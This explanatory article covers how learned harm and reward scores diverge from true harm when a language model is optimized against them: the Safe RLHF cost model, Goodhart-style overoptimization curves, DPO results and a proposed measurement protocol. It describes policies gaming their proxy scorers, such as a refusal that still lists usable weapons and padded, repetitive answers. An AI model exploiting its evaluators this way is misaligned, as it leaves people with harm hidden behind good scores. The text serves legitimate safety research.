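# How learned harm scores part from real harm as a language model is optimized against them

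## What is a cost model, and what does it mean for its score to part from real harm?

A cost model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, which is higher for more harmful responses. Developers fit it to human judgements of harm, then use its scores to train the language model towards safer answers, because people cannot rate every response produced during training. The cost model only approximates human judgement, however, and training favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that do not reduce the harm. How far the score diverges from real harm has to be measured. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models that score the general quality of a response, and there is less evidence on models that score harm.

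### From comparisons to scores

Cost models grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of fitting a language model to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with response y.

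The preferences usually come in pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns many such picks into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the formula gives the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the annotators' picks as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward model has no natural zero. This hardly matters for a quality score, but a safety score needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable, which comparisons alone do not provide.

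### The Safe RLHF cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a cost model with such a line in *Safe RLHF*. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful, and an annotator who must give one overall verdict has to decide privately how to weigh the two. So they asked annotators about helpfulness and harm separately. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single combined preference.

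*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the companion dataset that the labelling scheme comes from. Annotators first check each prompt and response, taken together, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A provocative question and an answer that defuses it can therefore be labelled safe. The annotators then rank several responses to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must rank above every unsafe one.

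These labels are noisy, especially the harmlessness rankings, from which a cost model learns degrees of harm. In the larger release of the dataset, annotators agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.68% of the time and on the ranking only 60.91% of the time.

Dai and colleagues train the cost model C on both kinds of label. Take a pair in which annotators ranked y₁ as the more harmful response and y₂ as the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss, which training makes as small as possible on average, is

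L = − log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(y₂) ).

The ranking term, on the left, is Bradley–Terry again, except that the "winner" is now the more harmful response. The other two terms together form the sign term, which fixes the zero point of the score. Suppose the annotators labelled a response unsafe. The sign term adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the response +2, and 2.13 if the model scores it −2. For a safe response, the two figures are swapped. The loss therefore pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

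If an imagined response y₀ lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero, then σ(C(y)) equals σ(C(y) − C(y₀)), the Bradley–Terry probability that y is more harmful than y₀. A score of zero therefore means even odds. Nobody has to write y₀, because the safe/unsafe labels already mark which side of the border each response is on.

In practice, the sign term helps the cost model separate safe responses from unsafe ones. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness rankings alone, it predicted 69.5% of held-out preferences but only 55.4% of safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The full loss raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62% in the first round of training. In the second and third rounds, on newly collected data, safety-label accuracy was 84.54% and 85.88%. So even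 before anyone had trained a policy against them, the later cost models put about one in seven held-out responses on the wrong side of zero.

The training loss fits scores to the odds that annotators will call a response unsafe, so a score of +6 means they very probably would. A response at +6 need not be twice as harmful as one at +3, and nothing in the training data refers to the injury or loss that an answer might cause.

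### Training under a cost limit

With a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, Safe RLHF trains the policy on a constrained problem:

maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ limit,

where both averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require C ≤ 0 for every single response, but reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that, so they settled for the average. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. (Their paper writes the limit as −d. Others write it directly: *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has d for the limit itself, and Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, have C_limit.)

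To solve the problem, the algorithm trains the policy on R − λC, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the current price of cost in units of reward. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the price by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − limit),

where α is a small step size and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs. In the first round λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost then lies two points above the limit, λ grows by about 2% in one update and harm weighs a little more in the next policy step. If it lies two points below, λ shrinks by about 2% and helpfulness gets more room. The logarithm keeps λ positive. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights bought one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the moving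 multiplier.

The rule has an obvious weakness because λ depends only on the cost model's output. When the measured cost falls below the limit, λ falls in the same way whether the cost fell because responses have become less harmful or because the policy has moved into a region where the cost model errs.

Liu and colleagues give a formula that shows how strongly training can select for such errors. For a fixed λ, the ideal solution of the penalized problem is

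π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β ),

where r and c are the reward and cost scores, π₀ is the policy before training and β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from it. Take two responses that are equally helpful, equally harmful and at first equally likely, and suppose the cost model scores one of them a single point too low. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the underrated response ends up e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Real training runs stop somewhere short of this ideal, but they move in its direction.

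### Proxy cost, gold cost and KL distance

Measuring the divergence requires two scores. The proxy cost is the score from the cost model that training optimizes against. The gold cost is the harm score from a stronger standard, which can be a larger model, a held-out model, or human raters. Researchers use this standard only for checking, not in the training loop. The proxy–gold gap is the gold cost minus the proxy cost on a common scale, and it is positive when the proxy understates harm.

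One answer from Dai and colleagues' red-teaming, in which researchers tried to prompt the model into harmful answers, suggests how a cost model's score can differ from real harm. A researcher asked the first-round model for the ideal murder weapon. The model refused, said which weapons would be easy to carry and use, and then refused again. A careful rater would mark that answer unsafe, but a cost model that has learned to associate the wording of a refusal with safety would score it too low.

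Gold cost is itself a stand-in for real harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of general-quality rewards, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that their set-up captures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers can choose a response that merely looks right. Similarly, raters who judge harm using 14 categories may miss a risk that no category covers. A fall in gold cost is better evidence of less harm than a fall in proxy cost, but it is not proof.

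The usual horizontal axis in these experiments is the KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the trained policy from the starting policy. To compute it, one samples responses y from the trained policy and averages

log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The distance is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting policy would rarely have given. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores best. It involves no training, and Gao and colleagues calculate its distance with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a distance of about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

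KL distance measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of direction. As Gao and colleagues note, some changes to a policy increase this distance without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. They also found that reinforcement learning increases KL distance far more than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization. KL distance is therefore better for comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) within one method than for comparing different methods.

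### Flattening and reversal

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the gold measure stops improving and starts to get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiments on general quality, Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall as the policy was optimized against the proxy. The shape of the curves differs between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Lower costs are better, so the sign of overoptimization here is a gold cost that falls and then rises.

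Flattening and reversal are easy to confuse. In flattening, gold cost stops falling while proxy cost still falls. In reversal, gold cost starts to rise. The invented figures below show both patterns for the same proxy curve, on a scale where zero separates safe from unsafe.

| Checkpoint | KL distance (nats) | Proxy cost | Gold cost, flattening | Gold cost, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
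| 2 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | −4.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 40 | −6.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The turning point, the amount of optimization at which the gold measure is best, is 10 nats in both runs. A developer who stops at checkpoint 5 of the flattening run has wasted some computation and has a score that badly overstates the model's safety, but the model is as safe as it was at checkpoint 3. In the reversal run, the last 30 nats moved the average response back across the line and left the model nearly as harmful at checkpoint 5 as the untrained policy. Only the reversal run counts as overoptimization under the definition above.

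The direction of the gold curve distinguishes the two cases. The gap between the scores is not enough, because it is already half a point at checkpoint 2, while training is still reducing real harm, and it then widens in both runs. The cost limit does not distinguish them either, because with the limit at −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, both runs satisfy the constraint from checkpoint 4 onwards, even though gold cost in the reversal run is by then above zero and rising.

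### Why this is not overfitting

Overoptimization resembles the more familiar problem of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. Lambert's book chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes the two by what is compared. In overfitting, the same measure gives different results on two sets of data, as accuracy improves on the training set and drops on held-out examples. In overoptimization, the policy improves on the proxy objective for both training prompts and new ones, but the proxy isn't quite the right objective.

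This suggests a simple check for a cost model, which is to run the trained policy on prompts it has never seen and compute both proxy cost and gold cost. If proxy cost is low on the training prompts and high on the new ones, the policy has overfitted, and training on a wider range of prompts may fix it. If proxy cost is low on the new prompts too while gold cost has stopped falling or has risen, the policy has learned a general way to get low scores from the cost model. Scoring more prompts with the same cost model would not reveal this problem, because proxy cost would still be low.

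Overfitting and overoptimization are harder to separate when the cost model itself is being trained. A cost model can overfit its training labels, which Lambert lists among the errors that may lie behind overoptimization in the policy. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The two still differ in practice, because only a measure from outside the training loop can expose a faulty cost model. When Dai and colleagues chose which checkpoints of Safe RLHF to keep, they had human evaluators assess a small set of responses and added scores from separate models trained on the data of all three rounds, citing over-optimization as the reason.

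## How is the gap measured with a stronger model in place of human raters?

Plotting gold score against KL distance takes a very large number of ratings. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so each point needs many comparisons, and fitting a formula needs many curves. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model. This model labels the training data for smaller reward models, then scores the policies trained against them. Since every label comes from the large model, its score is correct by construction, and researchers can compute it for any response at any stage of training.

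The gold model scores the quality of a response by how well it follows an instruction, and nobody in the experiment rated harm separately. Higher is better for this score, unlike for a harm cost, so overoptimization appears as a gold score that rises and then falls, and the proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score.

### From 100,000 labels to two curves

Gao and colleagues used the setup of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

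1. A starting policy, which is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, gives two answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and see only which answer won, never the gold scores.
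4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, either by best-of-n sampling or by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both models and plotted the two scores against the square root of the KL distance.

The labels contain no noise, so the answer with the higher gold score always wins the comparison, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but that made the results noisier. They left out two proxies below 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance on held-out pairs.

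### Putting both scores on one scale

The difference between the two models' raw scores isn't meaningful, because reward models have no natural zero and can differ in spread. Gao and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores after the runs finished. They subtracted each model's average score on the starting policy from all of that model's scores, so both curves begin at zero. They then rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

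The proxies needed a further correction because their training labels had no noise. If two answers have gold scores 0.1 apart, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one only a 52% chance of winning, but the label records its win as certain. A proxy trained on such labels becomes overconfident, and its scores spread too widely or too narrowly to compare with gold scores. Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on a validation set.

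These adjustments don't change which of two answers a proxy ranks higher, so best-of-n picks the same answers as before. Gao and colleagues expected little effect on PPO either, because its optimizer adjusts to the scale of the loss. The adjustments do affect the size of the gap, but shifting or stretching the gold curve vertically leaves its turning point at the same KL distance.

### The distance travelled by best-of-n

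A short derivation shows why the best-of-n distance depends on n alone. Rank all the responses that the policy might give to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that a particular response beats. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. Keeping the best of n makes a response at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which favours the top of the ranking. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses:

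KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n among the winners. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. It uses no property of the proxy, so a good reward model and a useless one carry the policy equally far for the same n.

A single set of samples is enough to measure the gold score at many values of n. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which Gao and colleagues also used. Researchers draw N responses once, sort them by proxy score, and take a weighted average of their gold scores. The response in place i from the bottom gets the weight C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the chance that the response would have the highest proxy score in a random draw of n from the N. The computation required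 still grows steeply, because each extra nat multiplies n by about 2.7. Coste and colleagues needed roughly 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which reached only 8.4 nats.

### Two formulas and their turning points

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL distance. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. They found that the gold score R follows one formula under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning:

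best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces them. Safe RLHF uses the same letters for an unrelated step size and penalty weight.

The turning point is where the slope of the gold curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives d* = exp(α/β − 1). The coefficients in the table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

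| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at d* | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Illustrative α and β | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| d* | 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 | exp(3 − 1) = 7.39 |
| KL distance at d* | 6.25 nats | 54.6 nats |
| Gold score at d* | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL distance at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 403 nats |

In the best-of-n example, the gold score peaks when the sampler keeps the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, which is too much computation to be practical. A reinforcement-learning run doesn't have this limit, because every step can move the model further from its starting point.

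The logarithm also makes the turning point much harder to predict for reinforcement learning. If β in the table were 10% lower, the best-of-n peak would move from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 55 to 106. A small error in a fitted coefficient can therefore make the forecast for a training run wrong by about a factor of two.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new points fell close to the curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of the runs and checked it on the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the whole runs when they picked the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start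 of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolates worse.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It seems to grow roughly in line with d at large distances, but their fits kept underestimating it there, so they forecast the gold curve better than the gap. They warn against applying the curves to policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, which the GPT-3 models of 2022 were not.

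Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so increasing n in best-of-n sampling can never make the average answer worse. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula can produce all of these shapes if α and β take other signs, so the positive values they found are an empirical result about their models.

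### Proxy size, data and policy size

Optimizing against larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for all sizes and let only β vary. β fell as the proxies grew, which by the formula for d* puts the turning point later and the peak higher. This regularity lets researchers use small proxies to estimate the peak gold score for a larger one.

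More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655, so the proxies had lacked new examples rather than training time. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it may be a quirk of their set-up. They found no clean law relating α and β to the amount of data.

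Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for that missing law using newer models, again on general quality. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their training sets range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, which implies steeply diminishing returns. If going from about 500 comparisons to 8,000 raises the peak by a certain amount, raising it by the same amount again requires about 210,000 comparisons in total.

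Their theory explains the slow growth by treating optimization as a search for the best item in a large pool, guided only by the comparisons. In a simplified model, where the gold rewards of different responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy can be at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the permitted KL distance and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two, the policy has not moved far enough to use what the labels reveal. When the logarithm is smaller, the labels have run out of information and more distance buys nothing. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), which means that doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra distance.

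The square root of log M fits the peak closely, but the evidence for it over plain log M is not decisive. With noise-free labels, the square root did better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain log M explained 99.0%, and Aouad and colleagues could not distinguish the two statistically. They also enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest set covers just two prompts. Their law may therefore partly describe the value of varied prompts. Instead of training a policy, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning.

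The size of the policy had little effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap was nearly equal. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. If this held generally, a more capable policy would exploit a fixed reward model no faster than a weaker one. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish this, and both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

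### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues think reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-n because the two methods search differently. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so both the gains and the later losses occur at much larger distances. If a developer found that the gold score peaks at 6 nats with best-of-n and then stopped a PPO run at 6 nats, that would probably be far too early.

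Plotting gold score against proxy score instead makes reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike. For the same rise in proxy score, reinforcement learning at first raises the gold score less than best-of-n does, but it later reaches a higher peak. The proxy score is therefore a better basis for comparing the two methods, although optimization also inflates it.

Many developers add a KL penalty to the reward to try to prevent overoptimization. The penalty subtracts an amount proportional to log(π/π₀) from the reward for each response. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their main runs and varied it in a separate experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A penalized run settled at a smaller KL distance on the same gold curve, as if training had been stopped early. But its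 proxy score at that distance was higher than without the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap without improving the answers.

Gao and colleagues say this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults, so it may not hold in other set-ups. PPO itself also discourages large moves away from the most recent version of the policy. This seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

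### Noisy labels and public models

Human annotators label far less consistently than a gold model does. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, so they repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. They also replaced OpenAI's private models with public ones. The policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies, with 7 million to 1.3 billion, came from the Pythia family. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project, trained on human preferences. Its score again measured general quality.

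Larger proxies and more data still raised the gold score, and PPO runs that went on long enough still overoptimized. With clean labels, though, Coste and colleagues had difficulty seeing overoptimization in best-of-n, and they used the noisy labels to make it visible. Their range ended at 8.4 nats, so the gold score may start to fall beyond that point even with clean labels. Either way, a proxy trained on clean labels probably looks safer to optimize than one trained on ordinary human judgements.

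By the end of the PPO runs, the policy's answers had become long and repetitive. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeated several times that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Coste and colleagues suspect that the proxy had learned to reward length regardless of content.

With a single noisy proxy, a KL penalty of 0.2 was enough to stop the gold score from falling, but the final score was markedly lower than with a milder penalty. With an ensemble of proxies, a penalty of 0.01 was enough. The single-proxy result fits Gao and colleagues' view that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a strong enough penalty keeps the policy from reaching the point where the gold score peaks and starts to fall.

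KL distances in the two papers' PPO runs are not comparable, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not the number of nats at which they peak. The usual estimate averages log(π/π₀). Coste and colleagues instead average half its square, which avoids negative estimates and varies less from sample to sample. The two estimates agree only while the policy stays near its starting point. As written, their formula counts a response with a log-ratio of 10 as 50 nats, while the usual average counts it as 10.

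### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting policy. The policy in effect becomes its own reward model, with an implicit reward proportional to log(π/π₀). There is no outside proxy to exploit, so one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

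In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in place of a gold reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the penalty weight across seven settings so that the policies would end up at different KL distances from the starting model. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the gold score. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

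Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they are not enough to choose between the two formulas. Neither formula can hold at the extremes, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero. *RePO* (2025), which proposes another direct method, uses the same formula with GPT-4 win rates but replaces d with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses.

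Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and showed little or no decline under IPO. The two results are compatible because in a direct method the policy and the reward model are the same network. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to over-exploit.

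Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall in a similar way on a second dataset, Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. This dataset is more relevant to safety, but GPT-4's win rates still don't measure harm.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts preferences that were not in its training data. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

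Later results count against the idea that a proxy's validation performance predicts how well it holds up under optimization. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, but others with lower losses did. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO or SLiC model's implicit reward ranked pairs and how good its summaries were. They found a weak relation for IPO, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

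*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses as proxies language models that read two short stories and name the better one. Some of these judges write out their reasoning first, and the others answer immediately. On human-written stories, the judges that reason agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often than the others did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answer immediately trained the policy with the higher peak.

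Raychev and colleagues rated policies by Elo, the chess rating system, with the gold judge deciding each contest. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The reasoning judge did better on a test with a fixed set of stories, but that test didn't predict which judge would train the better policy, because the stories being judged changed as the policy changed.

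### How far can the gold model be trusted?

The gold model in these experiments is also a learned reward model, and it makes errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a validation accuracy of 75.2% for its 8-billion-parameter gold model, which was trained on human preferences over summaries and dialogues. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge matched the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out pairs. So the gold models, whose judgments the experiments treat as correct, disagree with people on about a fifth to a quarter of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, which no model could predict.

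In one example, Gao and colleagues asked the policy, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model correctly scored much lower, at −0.34. But the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes and the damage they do to passing vehicles, and the gold model wrongly scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A single question proves little, and averages over many questions are much smoother, but averaging does not remove an error that recurs from one question to the next.

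Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are the most troublesome because they don't show up in the gap. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real human feedback. All their reward models use the GPT-3 architecture. If both the proxy and the gold model overrate long answers, the policy learns to write long answers and both scores rise, so the plot shows improvement where human raters would see decline. The measured gap is then too small, and the turning point appears too late.

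The gold model can also err in the other direction. Optimization moves the policy towards answers unlike those the gold model was trained on, and the gold model may underrate some that people would like. Part of the fall in gold score after the peak could then come from these errors.

Using unrelated models as the gold judge and the proxy should reduce the errors they share. Aouad and colleagues paired a gold model from the Llama family with proxies from the Qwen family, and still found their smooth law. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen models for the gold judge, the proxies and the policies. They state that the gold judge's agreement with readers' votes on human-written stories does not show that it is reliable on what an optimized policy writes. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

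Gao and colleagues caution that their design does not capture human intent, a limit that would remain even if the gold model predicted human labels perfectly. They cite an earlier experiment in which people trained a robotic hand by choosing between video clips, and the hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model fitted to those choices would score the false grasp highly, as would a proxy trained on the gold model's labels, so the two curves would rise together.

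## What must change in the experiment when the score is a harm cost?

An experiment on harm can reuse most of the method from the experiments on general quality, but nobody seems to have published a full version. Four differently worded searches of arXiv found no study that plots gold cost against KL distance for a Safe RLHF-style cost model.

The nearest precedent is a study of harm, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which trained two language models mainly against Jev, a commercial safety judge. Two other judges scored the responses for measurement only. The main reward was one minus Jev's probability that a response is harmful, so the set-up had no ranking-based cost model or Lagrange multiplier. The study also compared an early stretch of training with a late one instead of tracking the scores against KL distance.

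A learned cost is easier to check in simulated control tasks such as driving, because the simulator supplies the true cost. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) compares a learned cost function with the true cost directly. For text, a gold standard has to replace the simulator's cost.

### A protocol built from published parts

The steps below combine Gao and colleagues' synthetic labels, the Safe RLHF loss and Lee and colleagues' way of scoring responses. This combination is untested.

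1. Choose a gold cost model much larger than the proxies, fitted to human harm labels, and freeze it. Check it against held-out human labels: of the responses it scores near zero, about half should be unsafe.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy and label them with the gold model. In each pair, the response with the higher gold cost counts as more harmful. Each response also gets a sign, +1 if its gold cost is above zero and −1 if it is below. Hold back 10% of the pairs for testing.
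3. Make a second copy of the labels with errors added, to imitate human annotators.
4. Train proxies of several sizes on several amounts of data, using the full Safe RLHF loss. Record ranking accuracy and sign accuracy separately.
5. Optimize against one proxy at a time. Begin with best-of-n on proxy cost alone, then run reinforcement learning at several fixed values of λ, including zero, and then with the moving multiplier. Keep the helpfulness reward model the same throughout.
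6. Save checkpoints often, especially early, when a small KL distance can bring a large change in behaviour.
7. At every checkpoint, draw several responses to each of the same held-out prompts and score them all with both the proxy and the gold model.
8. Plot the average proxy cost, the average gold cost and the share of responses with a gold cost above zero. Draw separate curves for harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts.

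Step 2 needs a starting policy that still gives harmful answers. By Dai and colleagues' counts, 59% of the labelled pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF contained at least one unsafe response, but only 17% did by the third round. A proxy trained only on late-round responses would have few harmful examples to learn from.

The agreement rates in the BeaverTails data are a rough guide to how much noise to add in step 3. If two annotators err independently, they agree on about 82% of safety labels when each errs 10% of the time, and on about 61% of rankings when each errs 27% of the time. These are close to the observed agreement rates, so flipping 10% of the signs and 27% of the rankings would imitate annotator error reasonably well. Real annotators probably make some of the same errors, which random flips don't reproduce.

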